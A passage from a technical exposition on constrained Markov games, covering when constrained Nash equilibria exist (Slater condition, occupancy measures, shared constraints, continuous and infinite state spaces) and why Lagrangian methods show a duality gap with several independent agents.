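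When an agent faces several others, the weaker condition can hold while the stronger one fails. Suppose an ambulance must choose between two roads, each of which jams only if the two other vehicles both take it. The ambulance must keep its probability of hitting a jam to at most 0.3. If the other two randomise independently, at least one of the roads jams with probability 1/4 or less, so the ambulance always has a response that meets its constraint with room to spare. This satisfies the weaker condition. The stronger one requires a single policy that meets the constraint whatever the others do, and the ambulance has none. The others can both take whichever road it uses at least half the time, and then it hits a jam with probability at least 1/2. In discounted games, the weaker condition is enough for an equilibrium to exist.

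If the bounds concern long-run average costs instead of discounted ones, the theorem needs a second condition, on the chain of states. Altman and colleagues state it for agents who each have their own chain. Under every stationary policy, the chain must have a single class of states that it keeps returning to, plus possibly some states that it leaves for good. Without this condition, long-run averages can jump. For example, a machine might start in state A, move to state B with probability $\delta$ at each step, and never return. For any positive $\delta$, it spends all its time in B in the long run, but for $\delta=0$ it stays in A forever. Discounted games do not need this condition because the discounted share of time in A is $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)$, which approaches 1 smoothly as $\delta$ shrinks.

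### Why the proof works with occupancy measures

An equilibrium is a joint policy that is a best response to itself. Proofs that one exists usually rely on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem concerns a map $F$ that assigns to each point $x$ of a convex, closed and bounded set $X$ a subset $F(x)$ of $X$. The map has a closed graph if $y\in F(x)$ whenever $x_k\to x$, $y_k\to y$ and $y_k\in F(x_k)$ for every $k$. If $F$ has a closed graph and each $F(x)$ is nonempty and convex, then some $x$ belongs to $F(x)$.

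For games without constraints, $x$ can be the joint policy and $F(x)$ the set of best responses. Bellman's equations compute the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it, and they give the best actions in each state separately. Any mixture of these actions is also a best response, so $F(x)$ is convex.

This fails under a cost bound, because the bound ties the states together. Suppose the warehouse robot enters an aisle with probability $x$ and, once inside, picks up a parcel with probability $y$. Its reward is $xy$, and a battery limit requires $xy\le\tfrac14$. Every policy with $xy=\tfrac14$ is then optimal, so the right $y$ depends on $x$ and can't be calculated from the aisle alone. The set of optimal policies also isn't convex, since $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac14,1)$ are both optimal but their midpoint $(\tfrac58,\tfrac58)$ has $xy\approx0.39$ and breaks the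 limit. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak therefore say that Bellman's equations are not enough for constrained games and that the set of joint stationary policies is the wrong set in which to seek a fixed point.

Averaging the occupancy measures of the two optimal robots gives another optimal policy. On average, the robots enter the aisle five-eighths of the time and pick up a parcel a quarter of the time. The resulting policy has $x=0.625$ and $y=0.25/0.625=0.4$, so $xy=\tfrac14$.

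### The proof, step by step

The following version covers discounted costs and finitely many states, and follows Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's arrangement. We first assume that every state $s$ has a positive starting probability $\nu(s)$.

For each agent $i$, let $X_i$ be the set of probability distributions $\mu_i(s,a_i)$ over states and the agent's own actions that assign each state $s$ a total probability of at least $(1-\gamma)\nu(s)$. All of agent $i$'s occupancy measures satisfy this, because the first step alone contributes $(1-\gamma)\nu(s)$. The set $X=X_1\times\dots\times X_n$ is convex, closed and bounded.

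**From measures to policies.** Given $(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n)$, we obtain a stationary policy $\pi_j$ by dividing each $\mu_j(s,a_j)$ by the total of $\mu_j$ over actions in state $s$. Because these totals are positive, $\pi_j$ is unique and varies continuously with $\mu_j$.

With the others' policies fixed at $\pi_{-i}$, agent $i$ faces a CMDP and can solve it by linear programming. Let $F_i$ be the set of optimal occupancy measures of this program, which represent agent $i$'s best responses, and let $F = F_1\times\dots\times F_n$. Without the cost bounds, the occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners come from deterministic policies, according to Altman, Sarkar and Solan in *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player*. The cost bounds make flat cuts through this solid, but the Slater condition guarantees that part of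 it remains, so an optimum exists. Any weighted average of two optimal measures meets the same bounds and earns the same reward, so $F_i$ is convex.

The **closed-graph** step needs slack. Suppose the others' policies $\pi_{-i}^k$ converge to $\pi_{-i}$ and agent $i$'s optimal measures against them converge to some $\mu$. Expected costs are continuous in the policies, so $\mu$ is feasible against $\pi_{-i}$. If $\mu$ were not optimal, some other feasible policy $\sigma$ would give a higher expected reward. But one of $\sigma$'s expected costs may equal its bound against $\pi_{-i}$ and exceed it against the nearby policies $\pi_{-i}^k$.

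Agent $i$ also has a fallback policy that costs at most $b-\xi$ against $\pi_{-i}$, with $\xi>0$. Against $\pi_{-i}^k$, policy $\sigma$ costs at most $b+\tau_k$ and the fallback at most $b-\xi+\tau_k$, where $\tau_k$ shrinks to zero. Mix their occupancy measures, giving the fallback the weight $\lambda_k=\tau_k/\xi$. The cost of the mixture is at most

$$(1-\lambda_k)(b+\tau_k)+\lambda_k(b-\xi+\tau_k)\;=\;b+\tau_k-\lambda_k\xi\;=\;b .$$

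The mixture is therefore feasible, and its reward approaches that of $\sigma$ as $\lambda_k$ goes to zero. For large $k$, its reward would then exceed that of the measure assumed optimal against $\pi_{-i}^k$, a contradiction. So $\mu$ is optimal and the graph is closed.

Kakutani's theorem gives measures $(\mu_1^*,\dots,\mu_n^*)$ in which each $\mu_i^*$ is optimal for agent $i$ against the policies derived from the others. Dividing once more turns these measures into stationary policies that form a constrained Nash equilibrium. The agents' measures may imply different visiting frequencies for the same state at an arbitrary point of $X$, but at the fixed point they all satisfy the same bookkeeping equations. These equations have only one solution, so the frequencies agree and are the ones these policies actually produce.

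If some states have a starting probability of zero, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak give those states a small total probability $1/m$, loosen the bounds slightly and find an equilibrium of the altered game. As $m$ grows, some sequence of these equilibria converges. They prove that its limit is an equilibrium of the original game by again using the mixture with the fallback policy. Altman and Shwartz instead proved continuity from results on how the solutions of a linear program change with its coefficients. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) uses slack in the same way as Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, for games whose rewards add up without discounting until play reaches a final set of states.

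So far the proof compares the equilibrium only with stationary deviations. An agent could also deviate to a history-dependent policy, such as using the bus lane only in odd-numbered rounds. But against stationary opponents, every such policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, and therefore the same reward and costs. For example, a driver who uses the lane only in odd rounds uses it with discounted frequency $1/(1+\gamma)$, and would get the same reward and costs by using it with that probability in every round. So if a history-dependent deviation were feasible and profitable, a stationary one would be too, and the fixed point rules that out. For average costs, *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* recalls that, under the chain condition, stationary policies can produce every occupancy measure that history-dependent policies can.

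The theorem guarantees that at least one equilibrium is stationary, but other equilibria may not be. If the other agents react to the past, for instance by punishing a violation, an agent's best response may have to depend on the past too.

### What fails at a bound of zero

In the driver's game with $v=0.1$, suppose the warden raises $q$ from 0.2 to 0.25. The driver's old policy $p=0.5$ now has a cost of 0.125, which exceeds $v$. Because the warden's change is small, the driver needs only a small correction. Mixing the old policy with legal parking, with a weight of one-fifth on legal parking, lowers $p$ to 0.4 and the cost to exactly 0.1.

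Suppose $v=0$ and the warden goes from $q=0$ to $q=0.001$. Always using the lane now costs 0.001. Legal parking costs 0, which equals the bound, so there is no slack for any use of the lane and the only feasible policy is $p=0$. The driver's best response stays at $p=0$ as $q$ shrinks towards zero, but it is $p=1$ at $q=0$. The graph of best responses therefore isn't closed, and Kakutani's theorem does not apply. The rest of the proof still holds, because the driver always has a feasible policy and the sets of best responses are convex.

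Altman and colleagues point out that this kind of jump can occur with a single agent. The driver still has an optimal policy for every fixed $q$, although a small error in estimating $q$ can lead to a badly wrong policy. The equilibrium disappears only because a second agent reacts to the jump.

Approximate equilibria still exist at $v=0$. If the warden inspects 1% of the time and the driver never uses the bus lane, the driver has no profitable permitted deviation, and the warden could gain only 0.005 by never inspecting. Smaller inspection rates give an ε-equilibrium for any ε above zero. An algorithm that seeks an approximate equilibrium can therefore succeed in a game that has no exact one, although in this example the warden must keep inspecting an empty lane at a small loss.

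The driver's multiplier at equilibrium is $1/(2v)$, which grows without limit as the bound tightens toward the bad case. At $v=0.1$, it is $1/q=5$. With a single agent, the multiplier is the extra reward per unit of relaxed bound. In a game, this holds only if the other agents' policies stay fixed. If $v$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the warden keeps inspecting 20% of the time, the driver gains 0.5, which matches the multiplier of 5. But in the new equilibrium, the warden inspects 40% of the time, and the driver uses the lane as often as before.

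### Equilibria as coupled linear programs

The proof also shows what the equilibria look like. Each agent's occupancy measure $\rho_i$ must solve the linear program for a CMDP whose rewards, costs and transition probabilities are the averages $\bar r_i$, $\bar c_i$ and $\bar p_i$. These averages depend on the other agents' policies, which are obtained by normalizing each $\rho_j$ over actions in each state, so the solution of each linear program determines coefficients in the others. A set of measures that solves all $n$ programs together is a fixed point and gives an equilibrium. Altman and colleagues note that, conversely, every stationary constrained Nash equilibrium in their version of the game comes from such a fixed point.

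Each program is easy to solve on its own, but together they do not form a linear program, because the coefficients of one agent's program contain another agent's variables. The existence proof relies on Kakutani's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium but gives no method for finding one. The obvious method, letting the agents solve their programs in turn, can cycle forever. In the driver's game with $v=0.1$, starting from $q=0$, it gives $p=1$, then $q=1$, then $p=0.1$, then $q=0$ again, and never approaches the equilibrium $(\tfrac12,\,0.2)$.

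### Who can guarantee their own safety

The Slater condition is easiest to satisfy when an agent's costs depend only on its own behaviour. In Altman and colleagues' example, mobile phones send signals to a common base station. The phones' signals interfere with one another, and each phone has a limit on its average transmission power. A phone can always reduce its own power to stay below its limit, however much power the others use.

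Even when an agent's costs depend on everyone's actions, it can meet its constraints if it can withdraw. The driver can park legally. In the two-agent example with shared rewards, the expected cost of both choosing action 2 may be at most 1/2. Either agent can bring this cost to zero alone by always choosing action 1, so the condition holds with a margin of 1/2. The fallback may be otherwise useless. A sender can't control the delay on a crowded network, but it can still meet a bound on the total delay of its own packets by sending none. The theorem requires only that the fallback exists, not that anyone uses it in equilibrium.

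A car that has stopped in the middle of a crowded junction can still be hit, and it may have no way to withdraw. Suppose that even the most careful driver faces a 2% risk of a collision when everyone else drives recklessly. A bound of 5% on that risk then satisfies the Slater condition, but a bound of 1% does not, even if the risk is practically zero when the others drive normally. This is because the condition covers every policy the others could adopt, including policies that would be terrible for them. Jordan and Kamgarpour object to the older, weaker assumption that each agent always has a feasible response, because when some agents violate safety constraints, the rest may have no feasible response.

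In their example, neither agent controls its own constraint. Two agents choose numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and each wants its own number to be small, with reward $-x_i$. Agent 1's constraint is $x_2\ge\tfrac12$, and agent 2's is $x_1\ge\tfrac12$. They are like two cyclists at night who each need the other's lamp to be bright but want to save their own battery. In a feasible pair, both numbers are at least 1/2. Either agent can then raise its reward by switching to 0 without violating its own constraint, so no feasible pair is an equilibrium.

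This failure is more serious than the driver's. The driver always has a feasible policy and only lacks slack, so any positive $v$ restores the equilibrium. A cyclist whose companion has a dim lamp has no feasible choice, and lowering the required brightness to another positive level does not restore an equilibrium. There are no good approximate equilibria either, since at every feasible pair each agent gains at least 1/2 by switching off. If both agents had to respect both constraints, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ would be an equilibrium, which is one reason why weaker conditions are enough for an equilibrium in games with shared constraints.

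The driver's game at $v=0$ also shows that an equilibrium is not guaranteed even if every agent always has a feasible response. Altman and colleagues mention that one could prove their theorem by treating the game as a single simultaneous choice and applying Debreu's 1952 result. That result also requires the feasible sets to vary continuously, and they derive this continuity from the Slater condition.

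The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the bound in the two-agent example drops to zero, no agent has slack, yet both choosing action 1 is still an equilibrium. A designer who wants to guarantee an equilibrium can often create slack by removing dangerous actions, for example with a speed limiter in every car, because each agent then has to be safe against fewer policies. In a small game, the designer can also check a proposed fallback policy by fixing it, treating all the other agents as a single opponent who tries to maximise the cost, and solving the resulting one-agent problem for each cost.

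### Continuous actions

Finite action sets exclude decisions over a continuous range, such as how fast to drive or how much power to use. According to Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, Alvarez-Mena and Hernández-Lerma extended the theorem in 2006 to compact metric action sets, which include closed intervals such as speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second, and kept the Slater condition. The rewards, costs and transition probabilities must be continuous in the actions, so the theorem does not cover a fine that jumps at the speed limit.

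The proof has the same structure, but the sums over actions become integrals, so each agent's program has infinitely many variables. The Fan–Glicksberg theorem, which extends Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces, replaces the original. In the proof, two occupancy measures are close if they give nearly the same average to every bounded continuous function. Always driving at 20.001 metres per second is then close to always driving at 20, although the two policies never choose the same action. Under this definition the set of measures is still compact, and the argument about mixing in a fallback policy still works.

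Alvarez-Mena and Hernández-Lerma use two queueing systems to illustrate their results and show clear differences between constrained and unconstrained games. The example of the driver and the warden also shows one such difference. Without the bound, the driver always uses the bus lane and the warden always inspects it, so neither has a reason to randomise. With $v=0.1$, both randomise in the only equilibrium, even though the warden has no constraint.

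## Existence with shared constraints and with infinitely many states

Two rescue workers have agreed to turn up together at least a quarter of the time, because neither can lift a beam alone. If they turn up independently with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their shared constraint is $pq\ge\tfrac14$. A worker whose partner never turns up cannot satisfy the constraint, so the Slater condition fails and the theorem of Altman and Shwartz does not apply. The game still has equilibria. If both workers prefer to stay home, every pair with $pq=\tfrac14$ is an equilibrium, because neither can turn up less often without breaking the agreement.

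### Debreu's theorem and Rosen's

Two older theorems about static games cover some of these cases. Debreu's theorem of 1952 allows every agent to have its own constraint, but requires that each agent have a feasible choice whatever the others do. Rosen's theorem of 1965 drops this requirement for agents who share all their constraints, as long as the set of feasible joint strategies is convex. Rosen also assumes that each agent's reward is concave in its own strategy, while Debreu assumes only quasi-concavity, which is weaker. The rescue workers' region $pq\ge\tfrac14$ is convex, so Rosen's theorem applies to them.

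Convexity matters because of how the agents' choices fit together. Given a joint strategy $x$, look for the feasible joint strategy $y$ that maximises

$$\sum_i V_i(y_i,x_{-i}),$$

the sum of what each agent would earn by switching to its part of $y$ while the others stay at $x$. If the feasible set is convex, the maximisers form a convex set, and Kakutani's theorem gives an $x^*$ that is a maximiser for itself. This $x^*$ is an equilibrium, because any permitted deviation by one agent is among the joint strategies $y$ that the maximisation has already considered.

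The argument fails for the two-agent example because its feasible set, $pq\le\tfrac12$, is not convex. If $x$ is the best equilibrium, $p=q\approx0.707$, both agents gain equally from raising their probabilities, so the maximisers are the feasible points with the largest $p+q$. The only such points are $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$, which are isolated from each other and do not include the equilibrium. Debreu's theorem still applies to this game, because either agent can always choose action 1.

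### A condition for each agent separately

Jordan and Kamgarpour extend existence to games that neither theorem covers. Their agents share constraints $g_j(x)\le b_j$. When the other agents' strategies are fixed, each cost $g_j$ must be convex in an agent's own strategy and each reward concave. (They write the constraints with the opposite sign, so their constraint functions are concave.) In addition, wherever constraints bind, every agent $i$ must have a direction $\delta_i$ in which changing its own strategy lowers all the binding costs at once:

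$$\langle \delta_i,\ \nabla_{x_i} g_j(x)\rangle<0\quad\text{for every binding constraint } j .$$

This is an agent-by-agent version of the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition, a standard assumption in optimisation with a single decision-maker. The theorem states that, under this condition, an equilibrium exists if at least one joint strategy is feasible. Unlike the Slater condition for games, it applies only to feasible joint strategies, so an agent need not have a strategy that restores feasibility when the other agents' strategies violate the constraint.

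In one example, two agents choose numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and the product $(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)$ must lie between $1/111$ and $1/11$. The feasible set consists of two curved bands, one with both numbers above 1/2 and one with both below. Debreu's theorem does not apply because agent 2 has no feasible choice if agent 1 chooses exactly 1/2. Rosen's does not apply either, since the pairs $(0.7,0.7)$ and $(0.3,0.3)$ are feasible but their midpoint is not. The new theorem applies because each agent's options form an interval and each agent can move the product away from whichever limit binds.

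Their second example requires only that the product be at least zero. The feasible set is two squares that touch at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and at that point neither agent can change the product alone, so the condition fails. When $x_2$ rises past $\tfrac12$, agent 1's options switch from $[0,\tfrac12]$ to $[\tfrac12,1]$. If agent 1 always prefers the largest number available, its best response jumps from $\tfrac12$ to $1$, so a proof that relies on continuous best responses fails.

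This set still has an equilibrium for any concave rewards. Each square is convex, so it has an equilibrium when the agents must stay inside it. If that equilibrium is not the centre, it is also an equilibrium of the full game, because an agent who gains options on the far side of 1/2 could already have moved towards them and preferred not to, and concavity means that moving further is no better. If both squares have their equilibrium at the centre, each agent prefers 1/2 to anything below or above it, so the centre is an equilibrium of the full game.

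### A shared constraint with no equilibrium

With three agents, an equilibrium can fail to exist. Suppose three radio operators each choose channel A or B, and the probability that all three choose the same channel must be at most $v$. Operator 1 earns 1 for matching operator 2's channel and loses 1 for matching operator 3's. Similarly, operator 2 earns 1 for matching operator 3 and loses 1 for matching operator 1, while operator 3 earns 1 for matching operator 1 and loses 1 for matching operator 2. Let $y_i$ be the probability that operator $i$ chooses channel B.

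If $v<\tfrac14$, this game has no equilibrium. The three probabilities cannot all equal some $y$, because the risk would be $y^3+(1-y)^3\ge\tfrac14$. So the channels can be renamed if necessary, and the operators renumbered in order round the circle, to give $y_1\ge y_2>y_3$. Operator 1 then wants to raise $y_1$, and operator 2 wants to lower $y_2$. The risk changes with $y_2$ at the rate $y_1+y_3-1$, so the constraint stops operator 2 only if $y_1+y_3<1$. In that case $y_1<1$, so only the constraint can stop operator 1, which requires $y_2+y_3>1$. The two inequalities cannot both hold, because $y_1\ge y_2$. So one of these two operators always has a profitable deviation that respects the constraint.

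The operators can satisfy the constraint strictly if two of them take channel A and the third takes B. But wherever $y_2+y_3=1$ and the risk equals $v$, operator 1 cannot change the risk, so the Jordan–Kamgarpour condition fails if $\delta_i$ must be a change that the agent can make. As printed, the condition allows any direction, even one that makes an agent's two probabilities sum to less than 1. The theorem would then wrongly cover the operators. Its proof needs each agent's options to change continuously with the others' strategies, and the operators' options do not.

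### Shrinking the feasible set to a point

The operators' feasible policies form a ring around the line on which all three probabilities are equal, and their best responses move them around it. A continuous map can move every point of a ring, as a rotation does, but any continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. Jordan and Kamgarpour use a result of Eilenberg and Montgomery and of Begle that replaces convexity with a weaker property, contractibility. A set is contractible if all its points can move continuously to a single point without leaving the set. A bent band is contractible, but a ring is not. Every continuous map from a compact contractible set to itself has a fixed point if the set is also locally contractible, which means roughly that small regions around each point can shrink to a point in the same way. Sets with reasonably regular edges, such as the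 bands, are locally contractible.

Their proof is easiest to follow with two agents who each choose one number. The first step takes every point in one connected piece of the feasible set and moves $x_2$ to the middle of agent 2's options, keeping $x_1$ fixed. These options form an interval, so the points stay inside the set. The points now lie on a curve with exactly one point for each possible $x_1$, and the second step slides them along it to the point where $x_1$ is in the middle of its range.

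Next, the agents respond one at a time. If they responded simultaneously, they could leave the feasible set, as they do from $(0.6,0.6)$ in the two-agent example. When they take turns, agent 1 moves to 0.833 and agent 2 then has to stay at 0.6. Subtracting a small penalty $\varepsilon\lVert x_i\rVert^2$ from each reward makes every best response unique, and a full round of responses is then a continuous map with a fixed point. Each strategy changes only on its owner's turn, so at a fixed point no strategy changes during the round, and every agent is already playing a best response. Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero gives an equilibrium of the original game.

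A permitted deviation stays within the same connected piece, because all the strategies between the old one and the new one are also feasible. Each piece therefore has its own equilibrium, so the game with two bands has at least two equilibria.

The proof for more than two agents in the paper's appendix needs a repair. It moves each agent once, in turn, to the middle of its options and concludes that all starting points end at the same point, but they may not. For example, if two agents must keep their numbers within 0.1 of each other, $(0.3,0.35)$ ends at $(0.35,0.35)$, while $(0.7,0.7)$ stays where it is. The two-agent argument above avoids this problem.

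The theorem covers Markov games with a single state, where expected rewards and costs are linear in each agent's probabilities. With more states, values are not concave in an agent's own policy, as with the warehouse robot. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave the question open for Markov games. In Markov games with shared constraints, the theorem of Altman and Shwartz still applies if every agent can meet the constraints alone. A game with a potential function has an equilibrium at any feasible policy that maximises that function.

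### Queues without a limit

The finite theorem also excludes many natural state spaces, such as the length of a queue, which can be 0, 1, 2 and so on. The fixed-point proof needs the set of distributions over states and actions to be compact, meaning that every sequence in the set has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. With infinitely many states, the set of all distributions is not compact. For example, the sequence of distributions concentrated on length 1, then length 2, then length 3 and so on has no convergent subsequence, because any limit would give every length probability 0.

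Earlier proofs restricted the game to finitely many states and then let the number of states grow. Alvarez-Mena and Hernández-Lerma needed nested finite sets of states such that the process hardly ever jumps from one set past the next. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak found that a later paper by Zhang and colleagues wrongly assumed that the sets $\{1,\dots,m\}$ always have this property. For example, a process that advances by two states at every step moves from state $m$ to state $m+2$, which is outside the next set, $\{1,\dots,m+1\}$.

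Jaśkiewicz and Nowak avoid the cut-off by keeping only the distributions that can arise in play. They treat all agents as one decision-maker, who may correlate their actions in any way, and collect the resulting occupancy measures. For each agent, they then keep the part that concerns its own actions. The resulting sets are convex and compact and contain every best response, so the rest of the proof for the finite case still works.

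Discounting prevents the escape to infinity. A queue that starts empty and grows by at most one customer per step cannot exceed length $k$ before step $k+1$. The discounted share of time it spends above $k$ is therefore at most $\gamma^{k+1}$, whatever the agents do. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $k=50$, this is less than half a percent.

The theorem shows that a constrained Nash equilibrium in stationary policies exists. It assumes compact action sets, the Slater condition, and rewards, costs and transition probabilities that are continuous in the actions. Rewards and costs may grow without bound across the states, as waiting times do, but only if very large values and very late steps contribute almost nothing to the expected total, uniformly over all policies. Without this assumption, costs can vanish in a limit. For example, if the $k$-th policy in a sequence incurs a cost of $k$ with probability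 $1/k$ and no cost otherwise, every policy has an expected cost of 1, but the limit has a cost of 0.

A simpler test is often enough. Suppose some function $w(s)\ge1$ exceeds all rewards and costs in state $s$, and its expected value grows by at most a factor $\delta$ per step. The test is met if $\delta\gamma<1$, the expected value of $w$ at the next step is continuous in the actions, and its expected value at the start is finite. With $\gamma=0.9$, the test covers costs that grow by 5% per step but not by 15%.

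### What goes wrong on a continuum

A state such as a car's position or a reservoir's level can take any value in an interval, which creates a new difficulty. In the two-agent example, suppose both agents see a random number $s$ between 0 and 1 before they act, and $s$ affects neither rewards nor costs. If we cut the interval into many equal strips, and both agents choose action 1 on the odd strips and action 2 on the even ones, they always choose the same action. They therefore earn $\tfrac12\cdot3+\tfrac12\cdot4=3.5$ and have an expected cost of 1/2.

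As the strips get thinner, each agent's policy over any fixed range of $s$ looks more like choosing either action with probability 1/2. The policies converge to this even mixture in the topology that existence proofs use to make the set of policies compact. But two agents who independently randomise this way earn only 2.75, with an expected cost of 1/4. Reward and cost both jump in the limit because taking each agent's limit separately loses the coordination between them. This problem does not arise with finitely many states, because policies cannot alternate ever faster.

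This game still has equilibria, since both agents can ignore $s$. But Levy and McLennan constructed a discounted game on a general state space that has no stationary Nash equilibrium, even without constraints. *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2023) shows that the example applies to constrained games too. A general existence theorem must therefore restrict the game or use a weaker kind of equilibrium.

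### Additive games

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021), in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*, restrict the game. ARAT stands for additive rewards and additive transitions. For two agents it means that

$$r_i(s,a_1,a_2)=r_i^1(s,a_1)+r_i^2(s,a_2),\qquad p(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)=q_1(s'\mid s,a_1)+q_2(s'\mid s,a_2),$$

and that every cost splits in the same way as the reward. The transitions work as if a coin decided, in each state, which agent's action drives the next move.

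In such a game, the expected reward in a state depends only on how often each agent chooses each of its own actions. Whether the agents coordinate those choices makes no difference, so the proof can use a limit that does not preserve their coordination. Additivity also makes it possible to recover each agent's policy, and its effect on everyone's rewards and costs, from that agent's own occupancy measure.

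The argument also assumes that transition probabilities have a density with respect to one fixed reference distribution, and that this density varies continuously with the actions. Two policies that differ only on a set of states with reference probability zero then lead to the same outcome, provided the starting distribution also gives that set probability zero. A car whose next position is fully determined by its current position and speed violates the density assumption, but some random noise in its movement can restore it. The Slater condition again provides slack in the constraints. A stationary constrained Nash equilibrium then exists, and no agent can gain by a permitted deviation, even one that depends on the whole history.

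Additivity holds for a bound on total emissions, where each agent adds its own amount, but not for collisions, which depend on the combination of the agents' actions. In the two-agent example, the cost is 1 only if both agents choose action 2, and no sum of one term per agent can produce this pattern. Many safety constraints also depend on the combination of actions, so the theorem is of limited use for them.

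### Weaker equilibria without additivity

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak keep rewards, costs and transitions general, but assume bounded rewards and costs, continuity in the actions and a density as above. They divide the state space into countably many cells so that rewards, costs and transitions are nearly the same for every state in a cell, then apply their theorem for countable state spaces. The resulting policies are constant on each cell.

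Translating them back to the original game introduces a small error, which may push a cost over its bound. The theorem therefore guarantees, for every $\varepsilon>0$, stationary policies whose costs exceed the bounds by at most $\varepsilon$ and from which no permitted deviation gains more than $\varepsilon$. They call this an approximate equilibrium, although it need not be feasible. They list as an open question whether there is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium whose costs stay within the bounds.

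In return, the theorem does not need the Slater condition. Every agent must still be able to meet its bounds against any stationary policies of the others, but it needs no slack in doing so, because the permitted excess provides the slack. In the game of the driver and the warden with a bound of zero, for example, the driver may use the bus lane half the time while the warden inspects it 2% of the time, which gives the driver an expected 0.01 tickets. The warden is indifferent, and the driver's only permitted deviation is to park legally and earn nothing.

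If each agent can always stay below its bounds by a fixed margin $\xi$, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then approximate equilibria exist that exceed none of the bounds. Tightening every bound by a small $\delta<\xi$ and applying the theorem with $\varepsilon=\delta$ gives policies whose costs exceed the tightened bounds by at most $\delta$, so they meet the original ones. A deviation that meets only the original bounds becomes permitted in the tightened game after mixing in, with weight $\delta/\xi$, a fallback policy that keeps the margin. This mixing changes the deviation's reward by at most $\delta/\xi$. No permitted deviation in the original game can therefore gain more than $\delta+\delta/\xi$, which can be made as small as desired by shrinking $\delta$. Whether such equilibria exist without this margin remains open.

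With the same kind of margin, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak also prove that an exact weak correlated equilibrium exists. Moulin and Vial introduced this weaker type of equilibrium for static games. A lottery draws a joint action in every state, and each agent must decide in advance whether to follow it. An agent that declines chooses its own policy, while the others' actions still come from the lottery. In equilibrium, the lottery meets all the bounds, and no agent can gain by switching to a policy that meets its own bounds. Unlike in the usual correlated equilibrium, agents cannot look at the draw before deciding.

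The lottery preserves the coordination that independent policies lose in the limit. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak take the limit of the agents' joint behaviour in their approximate equilibria as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, instead of the limit of each policy separately. In the example with thin strips, the joint limit is a lottery that picks action 1 for both agents or action 2 for both, with equal probability. It is a weak correlated equilibrium, since following it earns 3.5 and declining earns at most 3. In an additive game, each agent can play its own part of the lottery independently, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem on additive games is thus a special case, at least if the available actions are the same in every state.

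### Games that end

Some tasks have no natural discount factor. A rescue mission, for example, ends when everyone is safe and is judged by its total cost. Occupancy measures then give the expected number of visits to each state, and this number can be infinite.

*Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* studies games in which play eventually enters a set of final states where agents earn nothing more. The expected time to reach this set must have a bound that holds for all policies, and the probability of still playing after $t$ steps must become small at the same rate for all of them. A finite expected time under each policy is not enough. For example, suppose an agent can choose to leave a room with probability $1/k$ per step, for any positive integer $k$. Each such policy takes $k$ steps on average, but as $k$ grows the policies converge to staying forever. The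 uniform condition keeps the occupancy measures finite and their set compact.

The theorem also uses the Slater condition and gives a constrained Nash equilibrium in Markov policies on general state spaces. It replaces additivity with conditions that directly ensure that transitions, rewards and costs vary continuously with the policies, which excludes games such as the one with thin strips. Discounted games are a special case, because a discount factor $\gamma$ has the same effect as ending the game with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. The expected length is then $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, whatever the agents do.

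## Why Lagrange multipliers can fail with several agents

One way to look for an equilibrium is to extend the usual single-agent method, which penalizes cost and keeps adjusting the penalty. The method is even more useful with several agents if it works, because it turns a constrained game into an ordinary one. Each agent receives $r_i-\lambda c$ instead of $r_i$, the agents learn to play this new game with any algorithm for unconstrained games, and the multiplier $\lambda$ rises or falls with the measured cost. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the method to agents with a common objective. Alatur and colleagues note that such methods have done well in experiments but have no theoretical guarantees, and they use the two-agent example to prove that they can fail.

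### The gap in the two-agent example

In the example, the shared reward is 3 for "both 1", 4 for "both 2" and 2 otherwise, and only "both 2" has a cost, of 1, against a bound of 1/2. If the agents choose action 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(p,q,\lambda)=3-p-q+3pq-\lambda\big(pq-\tfrac12\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is a straight line in $p$ and a straight line in $q$, so some maximum lies at a corner, where neither agent randomises. "Both 1" gives $3+\lambda/2$ and "both 2" gives $4-\lambda/2$. Choosing differently gives $2+\lambda/2$, which is never the best. The dual function is therefore

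$$d(\lambda)=\max\big\{\,3+\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 4-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\big\}.$$

The first term rises with $\lambda$ and the second falls. They meet at $\lambda=1$, where $d$ reaches its lowest value, 3.5. The best feasible policy for agents who randomise independently is $p=q=\sqrt{1/2}$, with a reward of $4.5-\sqrt2\approx3.086$. The duality gap is therefore $3.5-(4.5-\sqrt2)=\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$.

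The agents could earn the full 3.5 if they watched the same coin and both played action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails. Their expected cost would be exactly 1/2. Agents that randomise independently cannot do this, because if each sometimes chooses action 1 and sometimes action 2, they will sometimes choose differently and earn only 2.

Alatur and colleagues explain the contrast with the one-agent case by imagining a single controller who picks the joint action. The controller faces a CMDP, which has no duality gap, but its optimal policy may not split into one independent policy per agent. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022) find no gap for correlated equilibria, where a common signal can coordinate the agents.

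### Slack does not close the gap

The example has a duality gap even though it satisfies the Slater condition with a slack of 1/2. With a single agent, slack is enough to rule out a gap, but only because the average of two occupancy measures is always the occupancy measure of some policy.

Let $P(b)$ be the best reward that independent agents can earn when the expected cost may be at most $b$. For a given value of $pq$, the reward $3-p-q+3pq$ is largest at $p=q$, which leads to

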